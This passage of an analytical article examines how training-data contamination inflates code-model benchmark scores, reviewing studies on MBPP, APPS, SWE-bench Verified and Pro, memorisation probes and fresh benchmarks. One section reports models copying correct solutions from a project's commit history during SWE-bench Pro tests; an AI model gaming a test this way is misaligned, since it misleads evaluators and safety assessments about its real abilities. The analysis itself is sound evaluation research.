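Nobody can measure c directly, but a model trained on other data gives some idea of how hard the problems are. Riddell and colleagues used CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on the Pile. It solved 11.5% of the 104 MBPP problems with a match in The Stack, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall. That works out to 12 of the 104 problems and 86 of the other 396 (21.7%).

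So the 104 problems appear harder than the rest, which makes exposure a more likely explanation for StarCoderBase's high score on them. If they were harder for StarCoderBase in the same proportion, c would be about 18% and the inflation about 11 points, more than the 7.8 in the table.

I would not put much weight on<br>that estimate, however.

The 104 problems include finding the smallest number in a list and subtracting one from a number, so it is odd that a model scored unusually low on them. The number of MBPP problems reported to have matches in both corpora is also wrong, as mentioned earlier. If that error arose because the researchers' lists of problems are misaligned, the control score could be for the wrong 104 problems.

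The control is even weaker for HumanEval, because the Pile also has matches for 16 of the 31 solutions that StarCoderBase had seen. That leaves only 15 problems for a clean comparison, and one more correct answer among them would raise a score by almost seven percentage points. CodeGen-NL solved 12 of the 20 problems whose solutions it had seen and 12 of the other 144, but that gap could again be due to exposure, difficulty or both.

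Exposure doesn't guarantee success. StarCoderBase got the `sum_series` problem wrong despite at least ten perfect matches in The Stack. The model wrote a function of the same name that adds every whole number below n instead of every second number from n down.

### Comparing models after removing the matches

Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. On MBPP, StarCoderBase-15.5B scored 41.6% and Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, scored 17.8%, a gap of 23.8 points. After Riddell and colleagues removed problems that had similar code in the training data, the gap fell to 13.9 points. They suggest that much of the difference between models may come from contamination.

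The 13.9-point gap comes from their loosest cutoff, which removes every problem with a match above 80. Removing only perfect matches leaves a gap of 16.8 points. They also removed a different set of problems for each model, based on its own training data, so the two models were scored on different problems. Scoring both on the problems that neither had seen would have been fairer. StarCoderBase stayed ahead at every cutoff, and the ranking of the three models they tested didn't change.

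### A large ratio with little effect on the score

Zhou and colleagues report that StarCoder-7B's pass@1 on APPS was 4.9 times as high on leaked problems as on the others (4.4% versus 0.9%). They conclude that leaked problems can significantly inflate scores.

The paper doesn't state how many leaked problems were in the test set, but its percentages narrow down the number. On leaked problems, the 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@3 of 13.3%, and the two smaller models each had 11.1%. APPS had 108 leaked problems in total, and 45 and 90 are the only counts up to 108 that fit both percentages. Of these, 45 is more likely because APPS has equal numbers of training and test problems.

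With 45 problems, a pass@3 of 13.3% means that the model solved six. The pass@1 and pass@2 figures fit if exactly one of three attempts succeeded on each:

$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{6 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{45} = 4.4\% \qquad \text{pass@}2 = \frac{6 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{45} = 8.9\%$$

The APPS test set has 5,000 problems, so λ is 0.009. Multiplying by the gap of 3.5 points gives an inflation of at most about 0.03 points. Even with 90 leaked problems, it would be 0.06 points, too small to notice when comparing two models' scores.

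The higher success rate on the leaked problems is unlikely to be due to chance, since the model would have solved only about one of the 45 at its success rate on the other problems. But Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the leaked problems were easier. Many of them matched files in LeetCode repositories, which may contain fewer of the hardest APPS problems.

### Adding test questions to the training data

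Researchers can avoid the difficulty problem by choosing at random which questions go into a model's training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues did this with seven multiple-choice benchmarks in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They trained models from scratch on data that repeated some questions 4 to 144 times, and held back 10,000 others for comparison.

The main models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common guideline known as Chinchilla scaling. At this ratio, a model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49% of the questions held out of training, 65% of those it had seen four times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times.

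More training on other data reduced the effect. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised scores by 18 points when training used twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but there was no detectable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. Bordt and colleagues also added benchmark questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. Four copies raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a later experiment with many of the same questions, in which the effect also grew with repetition and faded as training went on.

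By this measure, StarCoder may not have had enough training to forget everything. It has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, a little over three times the Chinchilla amount for its size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained once on the 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3 would get 35 times the Chinchilla amount, so a benchmark file that appears once might have little effect. Extrapolating from these experiments is risky, though, because larger models memorise more easily and code benchmarks aren't multiple choice.

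### Why writing an answer is different from choosing one

To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas to write out a memorised solution it has to get a long series of tokens right. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how contamination affects written solutions, using MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition maths problems. They trained separate models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set.

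With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models, but at about 100 copies they rose sharply. That is very heavy contamination. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies would be about 2% of the training data for the largest model, which has 344 million parameters. Bordt and colleagues had seen large gains from four copies, likely because their models had to choose an answer rather than write one.

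Even one copy of the test set affected the model's predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest average prediction error on it that a model of any size could reach with clean data. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had a lower error than that. So a method that uses token probabilities might detect contamination that hasn't yet changed the score.

Solution length and sampling temperature also matter. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at zero the model always writes its most probable token. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised solution a probability of 0.99. At temperature zero it will reproduce the whole solution. If it instead samples according to these probabilities, its chance of reproducing a solution of L tokens is:

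$$0.99^L$$

If a model has a 99% chance of sampling each token of a memorised solution correctly, it has a 61% chance of reproducing a 50-token function but a 2% chance of reproducing a 400-token one. The experiments showed a similar pattern. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The drop was larger for long solutions. Memorised answers to HumanEval, which are short, should therefore be reproduced more reliably under random sampling than memorised SWE-bench patches. Two evaluations of the same contaminated model could also disagree because they used different temperatures.

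### Deliberate contamination of code models

Yang and colleagues ran similar experiments on code. They trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch on 160,000 Java functions or 250,000 Python functions, adding test items in each of their four cases of contamination: input only, output only, both separately, and both as a pair. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 100,000 examples of tasks such as generating or translating code.

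None of the four kinds of contamination made a significant difference after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, however, paired contamination raised GPT-2's scores on every task. For translating Java to C#, its score on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to the reference solution, rose from 10.0 to 41.5 out of 100. Some of the other gains were large in percentage terms but small in points, such as an 85% increase in one score for Python code generation, from 1.17 to 2.17 out of 100. With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the effect was visible at first and faded as fine-tuning continued.

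This fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found when they fine-tuned contaminated models on MATH's official training problems. Fine-tuning improved predictions on the test set for models that had seen that set fewer than ten times, but worsened predictions for models that had seen it more often. The heavily contaminated models seem to have forgotten memorised answers faster than they learned to solve new problems.

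Retraining StarCoder and LLaMA would have been too expensive, so Yang and colleagues tested the existing models on sets of 100 functions from their real training data and on copies with some names changed, such as `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`. When a description and its code had appeared together in training, the models' output was closer to the reference for the originals than for the renamed copies. On code generation, scores for the originals were 5.6% to 21.8% higher in relative terms.

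| StarCoder, score out of 100 | Original | Renamed copy | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, description and code seen together | 27.9 | 25.4 | 10.1% |
| Python, description and code seen together | 5.8 | 4.7 | 21.8% |
| Java, only the code seen | 47.8 | 50.8 | −5.9% |
| Python, only the code seen | 39.8 | 40.6 | −2.0% |

The scores in the table are for CrystalBLEU, which counts shared runs of words but ignores very common ones.

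The renamed copies are an imperfect comparison. A model that has seen the original has also seen most of the copy, so the gap in scores could understate the effect of exposure. But the new names may be less natural and harder to predict, which would make the gap overstate the effect.

The statistical tests were apparently one-sided, although the researchers describe them as two-sided. With five runs per group, a two-sided test of this kind can't give a p-value below 0.008, but the results include several of 0.004. If so, the tests could detect only higher scores on the originals, and in some comparisons scores were clearly lower on the originals. When LLaMA translated Python to Java, for example, its CodeBLEU score was 24.8 on the originals and 26.5 on the renamed copies, with almost no variation between runs. Exposure is unlikely to have made the originals harder, so the renaming itself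 probably shifted the scores. Some of the smaller gains from paired contamination could have the same cause.

Yang and colleagues go too far in advising developers not to spend effort removing code that appears without its matching description. They tested only 100 items per task and didn't measure pass@1. The MBPP results from StarCoderBase suggest that seeing solutions may help, although the evidence is confounded by difficulty. Code also often contains part of its own description, such as a function name like `sum_series` that roughly indicates what the function does.

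*Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that measured pass@1 after fine-tuning code models on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a benchmark. Pass@1 on that benchmark rose with the leaked share, but at 25% it was lower than before fine-tuning, so contamination doesn't always inflate a model's score. Training on a small set of examples can make a model worse at everything else, and at 25% that loss may have outweighed the gain from the leaked problems.

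### Soft contamination

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* examines whether training on reworded problems and different solutions also raises scores. Such equivalents are hard to keep out of training data. No published filtering method the researchers tested removed more than 0.3% of the equivalents they had found for MBPP problems.

In the main coding experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on versions of half the MBPP problems and tested it on the originals of both halves. One training set contained exact copies. Another contained reworded problem statements and new Python solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and the researchers checked against the tests. They also tested the model on HumanEval to see whether any gains carried over to another benchmark.

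| Fine-tuning data | Seen half of MBPP | Unseen half of MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar items that weren't equivalent | Not applicable | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on exact copies mainly raised scores on the problems the model had seen, while training on reworded versions raised scores on both halves almost equally. The 7.2-point gain on the unseen half is only about one and a half times its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, so it could be partly due to chance.

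If the gain is real, the formula at the start of this section can miss most of the effect. For the reworded versions, with half the problems seen, λ times the gap is 0.5 × (55.1 − 53.6), or less than one point, but the overall score rose by about eight points, from 46.4% to 54.4%. The formula uses the score on unseen problems as the clean baseline, and training on related problems had raised that score too. Searching a corpus more thoroughly for copies of individual items wouldn't fix this.

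It is less clear whether those eight points count as inflation. HumanEval rose by 11.7 points, even though the model hadn't been fine-tuned on versions of its problems. The model may have become better at writing short Python functions, which is what both benchmarks are meant to measure. The researchers call a gain shallow if it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, so the MBPP gain isn't shallow. They found a clearer example of a shallow gain with MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that test reasoning. Both exact copies and variants raised accuracy on seen and unseen mysteries by about 20 points, but not on another detective benchmark. However, Olmo 3 scored only slightly better than guessing on that other benchmark, so it may have been too hard to show an improvement.

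This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' results, which seem to show the opposite. When they reworded MATH problems or changed the numbers, their contaminated models scored close to zero, like the uncontaminated ones. But those models were at least 20 times smaller than Olmo 3, couldn't solve MATH problems without memorising them, and had seen only exact copies. Larger models that already have some of the relevant skills may get more from a reworded problem.

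The soft contamination paper also tests a level of contamination meant to be realistic. It estimates that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP problem, and applies this rate to MuSR. The experiment fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were variants of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on unseen mysteries was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than for models fine-tuned without the variants. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the accuracy of the model trained without variants fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

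The rate looks too high. MBPP's test set in that study has 257 problems, so at a rate of 4 in 10,000 for each problem, about 10% of Olmo 3's training data would have to be equivalent to some MBPP problem, unless many examples were equivalent to several problems at once. That is hard to believe of a corpus made up largely of general text. The rate also came from basic programming exercises, while the researchers found no natural equivalents of MuSR mysteries. The gain of 10 to 11 points therefore shows the effect that a high proportion of reworded problems can have, and the effect of the amounts found in ordinary training data could be much smaller.

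## SWE-bench Verified: a benchmark built from public repositories

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. After its release in August 2024, AI companies routinely reported their new models' scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it, partly because models could recall some of the answers.

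### How an item is made

Each item starts as a resolved issue in one of 12 popular Python repositories. In one item from Django, a web framework, a user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked usernames against a pattern that ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the string.

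To turn a fix like this into a test item, Jimenez and colleagues separated the tests in the pull request from the rest of its changes. They added the tests to the old code and ran them, then added the fix and ran them again. At least one test had to fail the first time and pass the second. A model writes its patch without seeing any of the tests. The patch has to pass the tests that the fix made pass, along with a median of 51 others per item that should pass both before and after the fix.

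This process needs little human work, which made a large benchmark possible. But the projects' programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, so a test can depend on details that are missing from the issue.

Jimenez and colleagues also looked for signs that models were reproducing newer versions of the projects by comparing their results on pull requests from before and after 2023. The models were told which files to change. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the earlier tasks and 4.23% of the later ones, and most other models showed similarly small differences. The exception was GPT-4, which was tested on a quarter of the benchmark and solved 1.96% of the earlier tasks and none of the later ones. The researchers found the results promising, but the scores were too low to be strong evidence either way.

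### How OpenAI chose 500 items

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety evaluations but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning for that setting, in the exact words the programmers chose while discussing the fix.

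With help from the SWE-bench team, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen items. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 on whether the issue left out necessary information and, separately, on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to exclude the item. Developers flagged 38.3% of items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other problems ruled out 68.3% of the sample.

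That left about 539 tasks, and OpenAI kept nearly all of them. It included as many as possible that would take an experienced developer over an hour, and chose the rest at random. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which would be expected if the review had removed impossible tasks.

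The developers checked whether the items were fair but did not check whether models had seen them. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated. Zhou and colleagues later searched StarCoder's training data and found 10.6% of the 500 items, though their search probably missed many others.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best published score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged.

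| Problem found | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the original pull request fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

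The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard, where unfair tests are most likely. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, whose tests could be so lenient that they accept wrong solutions. Because o3 would probably pass such tests every time, those tasks would never reach the auditors.

Epoch AI, a research group, has described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. One flawed task in six matters a great deal when comparing leading models that are a few points apart, though it hardly affects a comparison between models that score 20% and 50%.

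If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. Yet Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled partly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It therefore failed only 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82. Perhaps many of the flaws were less serious than the auditors thought, newer models are better at guessing what a test requires, or the models had already seen the fixes.

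One Django task provides direct evidence of this last possibility. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI confirms that it first appeared in Django 4.1. A model that remembers the parameter can use the name the tests expect, while an equally skilled model that doesn't is likely to choose another name and fail.

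This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Even if the model solved all 31 by recalling the answers, they would add only 6.2 percentage points to its score. The model could also have learned about `edit_only` without seeing the benchmark, because Django's release notes describe the parameter. A human programmer who had read them would have had the same advantage.

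### Questioning models about the answers

OpenAI then tested how much GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could recall. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to question the model and get it to reveal details. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply and could write the beginning of the model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In cases of strong contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

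All three models could reproduce parts of some fixes or problem descriptions. OpenAI published one example for each model, and they vary in strength.

Gemini's response is the most convincing. GPT-5 prompted it for the description and patch of the username task, giving only the task's ID, `django__django-11099`. Gemini named the right file and changed `$` to `\Z` in both places where the gold patch does. Django's current code wouldn't be enough to produce this response, because nothing in the username-checking code connects it with the number 11099. That is the number of the pull request on GitHub, so Gemini could have learned the connection there or from a copy of the benchmark.

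In GPT-5.2's example, Django shouldn't query the database when a login attempt has no username, according to the issue. GPT-5 quoted most of that sentence from the issue, and GPT-5.2 replied with the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. The password check is impressive because the hint didn't mention it. But OpenAI overstates the match when it calls the result the exact gold patch. GPT-5.2 put the condition before the lines that retrieve a username supplied under another name, such as `email`, so its version would reject some logins that the real fix accepts.

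Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a two-line comment from the astronomy library Astropy, word for word, and the four lines of code below it. The fix deleted all six lines. The example shows that Claude had seen the old code, which any model attempting the task can read in the repository. The question had already revealed that the fix stopped an automatic conversion.

OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 items produced strong evidence of contamination, so the audit doesn't give a contamination rate for any model. It also doesn't report a control test on fixes made after the models were trained, which would have shown how often persistent questioning and lenient judging led to false findings of recall. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figures.

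### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) ran tests with such controls in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the name of the repository, but no code, and asked them to name a file that the fix changed. The table shows the results for o3, which did best on Verified.

| Source of the issues | Number of issues | Correct file | Correct file, if the issue contains no paths or imports |
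|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular repositories | 245 | 55% | 47% |

The paper's abstract gives a best result of 53% for other repositories, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

Liang and colleagues take models' higher scores on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench as a sign that the models have memorised its items. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's reviewers left issues with vague descriptions out of Verified, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess. One version of GPT-4o did better on the rest of SWE-bench, scoring 66% compared with 62% on Verified.

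Comparing the rest of SWE-bench with newer issues from the same repositories is more informative, because OpenAI's reviewers hadn't selected either group for clarity. All ten models did worse on the newer issues, by 9 to 19 percentage points. This suggests the models had learned something about the older issues or their fixes. It could also mean their knowledge of the projects was out of date, if programmers had since added or moved files.

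In another test, the researchers deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them again. On Verified, 34.9% of the 5-grams in Claude 4 Opus's output matched the corrected code, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues. In a third test, models were given only the code just before each change and asked to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of items. Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on newer issues, and some changes are only a line long, so it's unclear how many matches required memory of the fix.

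### Disguising the repository

A model might know the project well without remembering the fix. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* disguised the code to test how much this familiarity helps. The researchers reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes, changed the order of definitions and rewrote code near the bug. For example, Django's `QuerySet` class became `LedgerSuite`. They checked that the disguised code still had the same bug and passed the same other tests as the original.

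| Model | Original repository | Disguised repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 items with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Most of the drop came from the new names. Rewording the issue alone did not change the scores of two of the three models tested and lowered the third's by two points. In one Django task, a model took 37 steps with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, though it produced the same patch.

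New names could make a task harder even for a model that had never seen the project. For a class that handles database queries, `LedgerSuite` is a less helpful name than `QuerySet`. To check, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. This suggests that the new names don't make tasks harder in themselves, but the sample is small. On Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

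The results show that these models rely on knowing the projects. That knowledge is useful if the model will work on Django, but the score on the disguised repositories is probably a better guide for a company choosing a model for its own private code.

### Scores on items judged clean

Wu and colleagues estimated how much contamination raised scores on the public leaderboard. They treated an item as contaminated if its fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff and the researchers' tests suggested that the model had trained on that repository. For most of the top ten entries as of October 2025, this left 174 clean items. The entries scored 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the clean items than on all 500. The best entry scored 78.8% on the full set and 74.7% on the clean items.

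However, the clean items were harder. Developers had estimated that 15% of them would take over an hour, compared with 9% of the full benchmark. Because the paper's results are broken down by difficulty, readers can correct for this by weighting an entry's success rate on clean items at each difficulty level by that level's share of the full benchmark.

| Entry | All 500 items | Clean items | Clean items, same mix of difficulty |
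|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed (smallest drop) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet (largest drop) | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

The correction reduces the drop from 4.1 to 1.2 percentage points for the first entry and from 8.3 to 5.3 for the second. Difficulty may also explain some of the remaining drop. Items count as clean mainly because programmers later replaced the fix, and code that needs repeated changes may be harder to work on.

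Wu and colleagues highlight relative drops of over 20% on tasks estimated to take one to four hours. Only 25 of the clean items are in that group. The best entry solved nine of them, and two more successes would have almost eliminated its drop.

The overall effect was much larger for older models, with a relative drop of 42.5% in 2023 compared with 5.2% for the best entry in 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better, which is plausible because a model that can solve most tasks unaided gains less from remembering answers. The researchers also examined 30 items that the top entries consistently failed even though the fix had been public. In 16 of them, the models had looked for the bug in the wrong place.

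Some issues contain the solution to the task. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67% of successful patches were for tasks with the solution in the issue's text or comments. A model can copy such a solution without having seen it in training, so a search for contamination wouldn't explain its success.

### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports that it has 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial repositories. The 731 public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Scale AI chose their repositories partly because the licences might discourage developers from training models on the code.

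OpenAI also ran its contamination test on Pro and found fewer and milder cases, with no model reproducing a complete gold patch. However, Pro's tasks are longer, and a long patch is harder to reproduce exactly even for a model that has seen it, which weakens the evidence that Pro is less contaminated.

In May 2026 the company Datacurve checked 30 of Pro's tasks, using a language model to judge whether each solution was correct. VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result. The error rates also come from repeated attempts at a small set of tasks. Ten model setups attempted each task three times, so a single bad test could account for many of the errors.

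The firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history. This differs from contamination because the models found the answers during the test. Removing later commits from the repository would prevent it.

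OpenAI then published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set). Software engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder notes that one task's description asked for a single space but its test expected two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, from the news site The Stack (unrelated to the training corpus), dates the withdrawal to 8 July.

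The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. But models can still pass some broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these may have had tests that check too little, which the engineers gave as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The model passed at least 36 others despite tests that were too strict or descriptions that were vague or misleading.

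OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. When it withdrew its support, its published Pro score for GPT-5.5 was well below Anthropic's best. But the Datacurve study supports OpenAI's main finding, and OpenAI had recommended the benchmark only five months earlier.

The table gives the scores that the two companies had published by June 2026, as compiled by R&D World.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
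|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 58.6% |

Anthropic was therefore still reporting both scores four months after OpenAI gave up on Verified. OpenAI has since also withdrawn support for Pro, without naming a replacement. Academics kept using Verified into the autumn. In September 2026, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* described it as widely adopted for testing the most advanced models.

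Anthropic has screened its results for signs of memorisation, but accounts differ on what it did with the problems it flagged. *SWE Atlas* (2026) says that Anthropic excluded them from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. The footnote quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a post on a personal website, says only that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. The post adds that Anthropic didn't say which problems it flagged, so outsiders can't recalculate the score or apply the same screen to a competitor's model.

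### Coding scores in safety decisions

These scores also matter for safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what precautions a model needs. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy, the ability to act on its own. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard partly to inform safety discussions, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

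In a safety assessment, underestimating a model's capabilities is usually more dangerous than overestimating them, because a company might release the model with too few precautions. Unfair tests cause underestimates. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI moved from the original SWE-bench to Verified, although the model hadn't changed. Contamination can instead make a model look more capable of independent work than it is.

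The two errors won't necessarily cancel out, because their effect on the same task can vary between models. The `edit_only` task understates the ability of a model that wasn't trained on Django's release notes and may overstate the ability of one that was.

The software around a model can affect its score even more than either error. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early system that retrieved relevant files and 28.3% with CodeR, a more elaborate system. OpenAI recommended testing models repeatedly, including after release, because outside developers may find better ways to use them.

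## Benchmarks and corpora designed to stay apart

Benchmark builders can try to keep problems out of training data by using new ones, keeping them private, or choosing code whose licence might deter model developers from training on it. They can also mark, encrypt or alter what they publish. Corpus builders can help by dating their snapshots and leaving out the projects that benchmarks use. Most of these measures need some cooperation from model developers and from people who copy benchmark files.

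### Problems newer than the training data

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark that keeps adding new problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. They record each contest's date and test each model only on problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't disclosed a cutoff. By May 2024 they had 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023.

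A DeepSeek model also did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), the developer's own paper, reports that DeepSeek's models and GPT-4-Turbo both scored higher on the July and August contests than on later ones, and warns of possible contamination. But DeepSeek's GitHub data goes up only to February 2023, according to Zhou and colleagues, so any leak probably came from other data, such as fine-tuning examples. The July and August contests may also have been easier. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found that later LiveCodeBench contests are harder, so it compares each model with others whose training data ends after the newest problem.

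Refreshing a benchmark like SWE-bench takes more work, because every task needs a version of the project that runs. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated this in *SWE-rebench*. They started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to GitHub issues and kept the 153,400 that met conditions such as resolving one issue and changing the tests. A language model then read files such as the README and wrote installation commands, revising them if they failed. This produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. Finally, a program checked each human-written fix against the tests, as for the original SWE-bench.

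The benchmark consists of 294 of the 21,336 resulting tasks. The public leaderboard marks a model's result as potentially contaminated if any of the issues are older than the model.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Microsoft, with monthly updates planned. The system's installer ignores any library version released after the code under test, since newer versions often break old projects. The first release of SWE-bench-Live had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025.

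A set of recent problems is protected only until someone builds a newer corpus. Zhou and colleagues found no LiveCodeBench problems in StarCoder's training data, which dates from 2022 or earlier, but version 3 of The Stack could include solutions to all 511. Badertdinov and colleagues released their tasks as training data, including the 294 in their benchmark. A developer who uses that release as intended will train on old benchmark tasks, so the benchmark depends on a steady supply of new ones.

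### How much lower scores are on new tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues ran the same models on SWE-bench Verified and on two batches of newer tasks. For four of the models, the table shows the share of tasks each one solved, averaged over five runs.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | January 2025 tasks | March–April 2025 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
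| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

All four models did worse on the newer tasks, but contamination isn't the only possible reason. Human reviewers had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tasks, while SWE-rebench relies on a model to judge task quality. In 67% of cases, that model correctly judged whether the tests were fair, and always giving the more common answer would have been correct in 56%. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible, which would lower every model's score.

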